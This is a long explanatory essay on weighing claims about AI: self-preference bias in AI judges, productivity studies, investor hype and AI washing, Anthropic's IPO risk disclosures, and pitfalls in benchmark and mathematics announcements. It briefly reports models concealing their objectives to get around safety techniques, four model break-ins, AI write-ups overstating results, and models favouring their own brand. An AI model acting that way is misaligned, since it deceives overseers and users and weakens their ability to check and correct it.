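Developers and researchers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, and users ask chatbots which product to buy. Names can also sway these judgements. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten short blog posts, then had all three models judge the 30 posts with no labels, true labels or false labels. False labels moved preference votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. The name "Claude" generally raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Claude picked its own posts as best 47% of the time with no labels, 60% with true labels and 18% when they carried Gemini's name.

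With only ten topics, the exact numbers are unreliable, but a much larger study found a related effect. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. In one task, a model had to match each pleasant or unpleasant word with one of two AI products. When the researchers used GPT-4o through the API, which doesn't tell the model its name, it showed no preference between GPT and Gemini. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its answers favoured GPT, compared with fewer than 1% when they told it that it was Gemini.

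The models also favoured the companies and chief executives linked to the identity they had been given, and the bias extended to their assessments of job candidates and AI technologies. It appeared even when that identity was "Kingo", a model the researchers made up. So a chatbot whose instructions name its maker may not be neutral about whether that maker is trustworthy.

On the other hand, the three AI models that Nahar and colleagues tested gave the faulty comments similar scores whatever the label. This may be because "human" and "AI" are weaker cues than a brand name, or because spotting a fallacy depends less on taste than choosing the best blog post does. All of these models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Anyone using an AI judge can easily remove the names before giving it the text.

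### Users' estimates of their own gains

Users can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster, though this kind of personal experience is usually a loyal user's best argument. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this with 16 programmers working on large software projects they knew well. Each of 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

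Loyalty probably doesn't explain why the programmers overestimated the time AI saved them. The researchers also asked experts in economics and machine learning for forecasts, and those experts predicted even bigger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. The programmers may have found the work less tiring with AI and mistaken that for speed.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility of no effect.

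METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The experiment therefore missed many of the most enthusiastic users, whose beliefs most need checking.

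Other measurements from 2026 point to real gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) estimates that AI made developers at one company keen on AI about 1.5 times as productive, less than the doubling advocates promise. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found coding gains across 718 firms, but only some of these gains carried through to the firms' output, partly because colleagues took longer to review the code. Newer models seem to help more. In a pilot experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

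Users' beliefs about how much AI helps them have risen too. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had multiplied that value by ten or more. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both were overstating the gain.

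Reviews of the research find a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the largest gains are those claimed by users and vendors and the smallest are those measured independently, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) finds that AI looks better in studies with looser reporting of results. However, these comparisons involve different people doing different work, and METR knows of only one study that measured belief and performance in the same programmers, its own 2025 trial. AI probably speeds up most programmers now, and they probably still overestimate the speedup, but nobody knows by how much.

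### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a pattern that might predict who overestimates a technology, based on his research on nuclear missile guidance in *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990). *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that people who are committed to a technology but don't build it doubt it least. In missile guidance, these people see only the finished accuracy figure, while the engineers who build the system know which tests were limited and which assumptions are shaky. Opponents of the technology, and supporters of a rival one, doubt it most. The name refers to a graph of doubt against distance from the builders, which dips at the committed users.

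Some evidence on AI fits this. In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains, while METR's own staff, who know how such estimates go wrong, reported the smallest of any group. METR leans towards thinking its staff are closer to the truth, but says they may be overcorrecting. In the survey of workers described earlier, managers, who are often further from the work than their employees, were also about twice as likely to trust AI over their own judgment.

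Other evidence counts against the idea that building AI makes people cautious about it. In METR's 2025 trial, the machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier developers, predicted almost the same savings as the economists did. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain in productivity in a company study that *Vibe Coding* compares with METR's trial. *Vibe Coding* attributes the difference between the two results to the method of measurement alone. This seems too strong, since the people and the code also differed, but neither study shows much sign of builders doubting what their product can do.

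AI may fit this pattern better on safety than on capability. Some of the most alarming forecasts come from people who work at frontier developers, and a devoted user who has only had pleasant conversations with a model might find them absurd. But this is a guess based on a few outspoken employees. Testing it would require asking builders, committed users and opponents about the same safety claim, which none of these studies did.

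### Measuring the effect on safety claims

Attachment to AI products is well documented, at least among people who post about it, but there is very little evidence on how it affects people's judgement of safety claims. A version of the name-swapping test described in the first section could measure that effect directly.

Researchers would recruit people who strongly favour ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and others with no favourite. In a first session, they would measure each person's attachment to the companies and knowledge of them, using questions hidden among others on unrelated subjects. A few weeks later, everyone would read a short report concluding that a new model is safe. In half the reports, outside testers had run thousands of long conversations, and in the other half, the company's own staff had run fifty short ones. The researchers would also choose at random whether the report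 carried the name of the reader's favourite company, a rival or an invented company.

The main question should be how likely the tests were to miss a serious fault, because fifty short conversations are not a thorough test, however good the company's record. If fans notice this weakness when the tests are attributed to a rival but overlook it when they are attributed to their favourite company, loyalty is the likely cause. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with a risk warning to see whether fans also play down bad news about a product they love.

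The study would probably need a few thousand people, because Liu and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 to detect a small effect, and this design divides people into many more groups. It would not show whether loyalty changes people's judgement or whether trusting people become loyal more easily. To find out, researchers could give a random half of the people with no favourite a free subscription for six months, then ask everyone to judge the same reports.

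## Investors, share prices and what companies tell them

Investors, like users, judge AI companies largely by what the companies tell them. But investors who believe a forecast also supply money that may help it come true. And US law gives investors rights that users lack, so a company selling shares has to tell them things it would leave out of an advertisement.

### Forecasts that attract money

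A frontier developer pays for computing power and staff long before it recovers the money from customers. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Its computing commitments total $750 billion (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), or about 23 years of revenue at that rate. Revenue is growing fast, from $4.6 billion in all of 2025, so the commitments aren't absurd, but the company needs funding in the meantime.

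*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and colleagues, 2006) argues that expectations help create the future they describe by attracting investment and guiding what people work on. Suppose a developer persuades investors that its next model will do the work of a junior lawyer, and uses their money to buy chips and hire engineers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A software firm starts building a product around the promised model, and law firms set aside money for it. If the model arrives on time, that is partly because people expected it.

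Computer chips are the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Chipmakers came to treat the trend as a schedule, because each expected its rivals to keep up with it.

A developer that loses investors' confidence may be unable to raise the money to train the model it promised, even if the model was feasible. So a chief executive's forecast is partly a plan, and its accuracy depends partly on whether investors believe it. Funding lets a company attempt what it promised, but doesn't guarantee success. Investors valued the blood-testing company Theranos at about $9 billion in 2014, but its machines couldn't reliably do most of the tests it had promised.

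Belsunces Gonçalves argues that vague promises last longer than precise ones. People can see when a narrowly defined technology has failed, but a company promising artificial general intelligence can change its products and dates and keep its backers. He gives a large role to venture capital firms, which fund unprofitable young companies hoping that a few will grow enormously. His argument explains how a company could raise money for years without results, but it isn't evidence that the frontier developers did so. Anthropic's revenue suggests that by 2026 many customers thought its models were worth paying for.

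### What a high valuation is evidence of

People buy shares for different reasons, and only some of them have to do with a company's technology, so a valuation of over a trillion dollars doesn't prove that the technology works.

Very capable models aren't enough to make a company's shares worth buying, because rivals with equally good models could force prices down until nobody makes much money. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could match models that had cost far more to develop. This was good news about what AI could do, but the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value in a day. Similarly, the railways that British investors rushed to fund in the 1840s worked well, but many shareholders still lost money.

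Another investor might think the models are ordinary but expect the company to profit from long contracts and loyal customers. A third might think the shares are overpriced but buy them anyway because she expects to sell them for more next month. The price combines all these beliefs, and nobody can tell from the price alone how much each contributed.

Anthropic's share price swung too widely in its first days of trading to reflect changes in Claude's capabilities. The company sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and soon reached $115. The following week they fell as low as $73.85, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). The company's implied value thus fell by about $740 billion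 and then recovered most of the loss, all within eleven days.

Observers disagreed about the fall in Anthropic's share price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause was not immediately clear. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reported that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while three other firms remained positive. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) pointed to a wider fall in technology shares and to worries that rising interest rates would make computing infrastructure more expensive.

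Some of the buying had nothing to do with opinions of AI, because index funds buy whatever is in the index they follow. BNN Bloomberg also reports an analytics firm's estimate that these funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. MSCI, which runs some of the most widely followed indexes, was due to add Anthropic at the close on 30 November, the day the shares rose 15.9%. This may have contributed to the rise, although traders knew about it in advance. Supply was also tight, because the public offering covered only about 6% of the company.

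A high valuation is some evidence that a technology works, because a company whose product plainly failed would struggle to stay highly valued for long. Revenue is better evidence, since customers use the product and can stop paying if it doesn't work. But someone who has seen good independent tests of a model learns very little more about its abilities from the share price.

Share prices are even less informative about catastrophe. An investor who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect on a bet that it will, and shareholders can lose no more than they put in, however much harm a company does to other people. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) suggests looking at long-term interest rates instead. People who expect either extinction or enormous wealth soon have less reason to save, which should push rates up. But rates also respond to inflation and government borrowing,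 so a rise would be hard to interpret.

### When a story moves share prices

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a hypothetical scenario for 2028 in which rapid progress in AI puts well-paid office workers out of work, they default on their mortgages, and share prices collapse. The report spread widely on social media and contributed to a one-day fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Shares in IBM and the software company Datadog fell, while those in the grocery chain Kroger and the cleaning-products maker Clorox rose.

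Tariffs were also in the news that day, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall Citrini caused. A vivid scenario could reasonably change investors' minds if they had overlooked a real possibility, but Citrini was describing an imagined future, not reporting a new result. The investors who sold because of the scenario were taking AI's abilities very seriously, which is another reason not to read falling share prices as doubt about the technology.

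*Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) describes an older, clearer case, that of EntreMed, a small biotechnology company. On a Sunday in May 1998, The New York Times ran a front-page article about a possible cancer treatment that the company had licensed. EntreMed's shares closed at about $12 on the Friday before the article and about $52 on the Monday after. Nature and several newspapers, including the Times, had reported the same discovery more than five months earlier. Since the article contained almost no new facts, investors had reacted to its prominence.

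### AI washing

If impressive claims about AI can raise a company's share price, the company has a reason to make them even if it uses little AI. Overstating how much AI a product or company uses in order to attract customers or investors is called AI washing.

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said it fed its clients' personal data into an AI system that helped it choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had not done this. The two firms paid penalties totalling $400,000.

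A more serious case followed in April 2025, when the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. He had raised more than $42 million after telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said that contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand, and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

Regulators could pursue these cases because they turned on a simple question: was the AI doing the work? Frontier developers plainly do have AI, so their exaggerations are more likely to concern what it can do or where it will lead. In a video for investors, Dario Amodei said that "if we do this right", the result could be "an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). No regulator could prove that false. US courts generally treat such vague optimism as puffery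 that no reasonable investor would rely on. The law against misleading investors therefore works best on the claims that are easiest to check, and offers little protection against deep hype. (Suits over what companies tell consumers about safety rest on different laws.)

It's unclear how much companies gain by talking about AI. Lui, Lee and Ngai (2022), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Investment on Firm Value*, studied 62 listed US companies that had announced investments in AI. On the day of the announcement, the companies' share prices fell by an average of 1.77% relative to what the wider market's movement would have predicted. Investors seem to have been more worried about the cost than hopeful about the technology.

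But all of those announcements came before ChatGPT, and the value of a fashionable label probably depends on investors' mood. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) examined 95 companies that adopted internet-related names during the internet boom. The companies' shares outperformed by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and even companies that did little business online gained. A new name can signal a real change of plan, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gain. It would take a similar study to show whether AI labels had the same effect in 2026.

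### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a prospectus describing its business and risks before it can sell shares to the public. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. Its risk factors take up about a third of the document and run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills.

The length of Anthropic's risk disclosures is only weak evidence that the company sees its business as unusually dangerous. The comparison with Meta makes the length look more unusual than it is. Meta, then called Facebook, filed in 2012, and the same chart in Mills' article gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

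The content is much more unusual. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of existential risks to humanity and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also admitted that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including its safety research, so a model that behaved badly could undermine the work meant to keep it in check. It said the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

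Anthropic also conceded that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, Mills reports. This is awkward because the company told investors in the same document that its success depends largely on having the best models. It also warned that insurers might not have enough money between them to cover a catastrophic accident.

### Why the law encourages warnings

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a filing for a share sale misstates an important fact, or omits one that the law requires or that is needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can also be liable, unless they investigated properly. The law measures losses from the offering price, so the risk of a suit rises when the shares fall below it. Anthropic's shares closed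 at $81.91 on 24 November, below their $83 offering price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*).

Leaving out a risk can therefore be very expensive, whereas companies are hardly ever sued for warning about a disaster that never happened.

An important exception is that a company can face legal trouble for saying that something might happen when it already has. Shareholders sued Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as only a possibility after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. An appeals court let the case go ahead in 2023, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place in 2024. This gave Anthropic's lawyers a strong reason to report the four break-ins by its models as events, and not just warn that a model might break into something.

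So the law punishes false reassurance much more than false alarm. Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of the four models pursuing goals beyond their tasks deserves more trust in a prospectus than in a blog post, because investors could sue if it were untrue. The statement could still be true only because Anthropic didn't look hard enough. The warning about human extinction gains much less credibility from appearing in the prospectus. Nolan notes that Amodei had already put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If Anthropic had left the warning out, an investor's lawyer could have quoted him in court, so the company had to include it almost regardless of how likely it thought extinction was.

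The State of AI, a small news site, argued before the filing that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, and that a signed document would change this. The filing did change this, mainly by making it riskier for the company to sound too reassuring.

Risk factors can give investors useful information. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2014) found that US companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that investors took the information into account. The most informative parts of Anthropic's list are probably those about its own models, because outsiders might not otherwise have learned what they disclose, and some describe things that have already happened.

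The filing is therefore more than an advertisement, since no marketing department would choose to tell customers that the product is getting harder to monitor or that the company might default on its computing contracts. But Anthropic did not admit to doing anything wrong by building these models, and the words "could" and "may" commit it to very little.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains instead that Anthropic covered AI's risks to its shareholders and ignored much of the harm it might do to everyone else. He says the filing mentions people relying too heavily on AI only once and never mentions workers losing their skills. Chakravorti has an interest here, because he runs a register of AI harms and wants the company to publish a second document covering the kinds of harm it lists, but anyone can check his claim by searching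 the filing. He seems right about what is missing, though the fault lies mostly with the law, which requires a prospectus to inform investors and not the public. He also points out that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", so talking about danger evidently carries some legal risk for the company.

### Selling the shares

Despite the warnings, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The public offering raised $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. All seven make chips or rent out computing power, so they profit when AI companies spend more. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence of confidence in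 Anthropic than the same sum would be from investors that have nothing to sell to Anthropic.

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for members of the public, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Few of these investors probably read all 69,800 words of the company's disclosures.

The high price doesn't prove that talk of extinction excites investors, though someone who thinks that warnings are marketing might take it that way. The company's revenue had grown enormously, and anyone following it already knew what Amodei thought about the risks. Investors may have bought because of the warnings, in spite of them or without thinking about them.

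OpenAI has not yet had to publish anything comparable. Its June filing was only a confidential draft (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September, Sam Altman postponed the IPO until 2027, saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) presented the delay as putting safety first.

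However, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported in June that Altman might wait until 2027 to get a $1 trillion valuation. Both reasons could be real, but since OpenAI was apparently considering the same delay months earlier to get a better price, the postponement is weak evidence that it will give up money for safety.

If OpenAI goes ahead, it must make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Readers could then compare the two companies under the same legal pressure. Which incidents OpenAI reports as having already happened, and how far it is willing to reassure investors who can sue over a false statement, will matter more than the number of pages.

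## Telling a technical result from the branding around it

Technical evidence is a better guide to what a model can do than share prices, loyal users or long legal filings. A result counts as technical evidence if other people could check it and it could have turned out differently. "Our model solved 61 of these 100 problems, and here are its answers" meets both conditions, since anyone competent can mark the answers and the model might have solved only 12. "Our model is a leap forward" doesn't count, because nobody can say what would make it false.

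Companies usually publish evidence and branding together, often in the same sentence. The branding doesn't invalidate the evidence, so the reader's task is to separate them.

### From a slogan to a testable statement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it compared using the model to "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence", which Leach quotes as an example of how companies market AI to individuals. A PhD is a qualification rather than a measure of intelligence. People who have one can usually answer hard exam questions in a narrow field, but they have also spent years on a problem that nobody had solved, and they know roughly where their knowledge runs out. OpenAI's slogan doesn't make clear which of these things the model can do.

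LaCroix and colleagues use the term "glosslighting" for ambiguity that lets a speaker impress people and then retreat to a narrow technical meaning if anyone objects. "PhD-level" can narrowly mean matching experts with PhDs on a test. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that an earlier model, o1, had answered about 77% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with about 70% for experts with PhDs. The company added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, a fair caveat that the later slogan dropped.

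LaCroix and colleagues also recall that in the 1970s the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers assumed what they were supposed to show by giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034, so that the programmer would have to convince people that G0034 did some part of understanding. Readers can do the same with slogans. If OpenAI had advertised a friend with G0034, customers would have asked what G0034 was, and the answer would have been something like an exam score.

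A testable version of the slogan might be, "On its first attempt and at its default settings, GPT-5 correctly answers more of these 200 unpublished physics questions than physicists with PhDs do in the same time." This could easily turn out to be false, and it claims much less than the slogan. If the company meant that the model can do a doctoral student's research, it would need a different statement and test.

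Studying the words used to describe a model can't settle what the model does. It may prove a theorem even if "reasoning" is a misleading name for what happens inside it.

### Questions to ask about a result

It helps to check first which version of the model produced the result, because companies sell several versions under one name and sometimes test one that they don't sell. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* explains that xAI offered an ordinary Grok 4 and a Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel and compares their answers. A customer who bought the ordinary model would not get Heavy's scores. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, took second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The version the public could download ranked 32nd.

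The next thing to check is what task the model attempted, because headline writers often name a broader one. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal, as Scientific American reported. Olympiad problems are very hard, but the people who set them know that each has a fairly short solution, which nobody knows about a research problem. So the score was strong evidence of ability in contests but weaker evidence of ability in research, though later models did go on to do research mathematics.

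A result also needs a comparison. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. A press release could truthfully have called either result an improvement, but readers couldn't have told how small it was without the human figure. The models' own write-ups overstated their results.

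The number of attempts can affect a reported success rate more than anything else. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, and its developer counts the task as done if any of ten attempts works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one works is about 89%. The developer can honestly report 89% for ten attempts, but a customer who tries once has a 20% chance of success.

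Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that makes a mistake on a task will probably repeat it. In the extreme case, a model completes the same 20% of tasks on every attempt, so ten attempts complete no more tasks than one. The share of tasks completed at least once in ten attempts will usually fall between that 20% and the 89% expected if attempts were independent.

Best-of-ten scores are reasonable when the user can easily recognise a right answer. If a programmer has an automatic test for her code, nine failures waste only time and computing power. But a patient who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis ten times may have no way to choose among the answers, so the 20% is the relevant number for him.

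Developers can also get extra attempts by building extra models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that the organisers of Chatbot Arena had let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, luck would put one on top. The researchers showed the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of a model, which got noticeably different scores. The organisers disputed parts of the analysis and said that private testing helps developers find the variant people like best. That may be true, but the winning variant's score will still tend to overstate how good it is.

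For many jobs, it matters more how often a model is right every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google researchers in November 2026, measures this with 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the upper limit of a model's ability and hide how reliable it is. Reliability is what counts when a model works alone on a long job. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it has a 54% chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake.

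Readers should also ask who chose the examples. A launch video might show the three best conversations out of three hundred. Critics choose their examples too, and a screenshot of a chatbot making a silly mistake shows that it can fail but not how often. The Google researchers said that they built their exam from questions some model had already got wrong. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it probably makes the models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general.

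In February 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. OpenAI (2026) said that at least five of the model's proofs had a high chance of being correct. Experts had rejected another proof that the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The challenge was meant to exclude human help, but The Stack reported that OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way and hadn't kept clear transcripts. Outsiders could therefore check the proofs but not how much of the work the model had done by itself.

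For a second batch of problems, the organisers of First Proof tested and graded the systems themselves. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best got six or seven out of ten. This score deserves more trust than OpenAI's own estimate, but it doesn't show how much the models had improved since February, because the problems were different.

A test can also stop measuring what it is supposed to measure. On a saturated benchmark, the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart, and the single-try scores on Google's exam are close to that point. The answers may also be in a model's training data or easy to find online. Epoch AI found that Grok 4 Heavy searched the web so readily that it often found published solutions to problems it was supposed to solve unaided. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's research test, but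 they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

A final question is what failures the developer reported. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten hard mathematical problems, produced by an internal version of its Astra model, and said that each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The company's Noam Brown acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The mathematics blog Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a rumour that the total was about 500.

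A rumour is weak evidence of how many problems OpenAI tried, but the number matters. It doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are valid, but it does affect the success rate and the cost per solution. If OpenAI tried 500 problems at up to $2,000 each, it succeeded 2% of the time and paid up to $100,000 per solution. If it tried twelve at the same price, it succeeded 83% of the time and paid up to $2,400 per solution.

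### How much each kind of support is worth

Anecdotes are the weakest evidence, even when the speaker is honest and experienced. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A demonstration the company picked is slightly better, because it shows that the model completed a task at least once. A developer's own test is better still, provided that the developer fixed the tasks in advance and counted every result. Independent evaluation removes the most obvious reason to doubt the score, because people outside the developer's control design, run and publish the test.

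A proof that a computer can check is the strongest evidence for a technical result, because its correctness doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or reputation. Few claims about AI can be supported by comparable evidence. A working attack on a piece of software comes close, which matters for judging Anthropic's claims about its model Claude Mythos.

This ranking is a default and has exceptions. For example, a developer that publishes all its model's answers gives readers more to check than an outside tester who publishes only a score. Strong evidence can also support only a very narrow claim. A checked proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem is new, that the model found the proof without help, or that it will be able to prove the next one.

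### The Erdős claim of October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website and marking which were still open. Anyone could pick a problem listed as open and try an AI model on it.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the site that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution,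 according to The Decoder.

"Listed as open" was accurate, and "previously unsolved" was false. Weil could have avoided the mistake by asking whether the answers already existed.

Some of the criticism also went too far. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind, reasonably called the episode "embarrassing". But Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet", and treated the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting fuzzier. The model had found papers that the site's own curator had missed, which is a useful ability. And the post was good evidence only about how far to trust Weil's announcements, because a careless executive was about as likely to write it if OpenAI's models were about to improve as if they were about to stall.

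People with no company to promote made the same mistake. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used AI to solve Erdős problem 333, and that they believed this was the first case of its kind. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto said he had made this mistake twice. In January, a Google DeepMind team that had checked 700 "open" problems reported four new solutions and nine forgotten old ones. The website's label was evidently easy to misread, so commercial motives don't fully explain Weil's error.

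Real solutions soon followed. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, giving readers both the number solved and the total.

The same month, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a set number of points on a plane. This time the company published the proof along with a paper of comments on it by nine leading mathematicians, which was a far better way to announce a result than Weil's post. One of the nine, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation".

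### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

The headline figure of 722 counts papers, not solved problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems tried. These were open problems, some of which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so a 6% success rate is better than it sounds.

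Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average one took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Repeated attempts at each problem therefore don't seem to explain the results. Selection happened across problems instead, and this time OpenAI published statistics on how many it had tried. It was less open about its methods. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders couldn't run the model either, but whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how someone found it.

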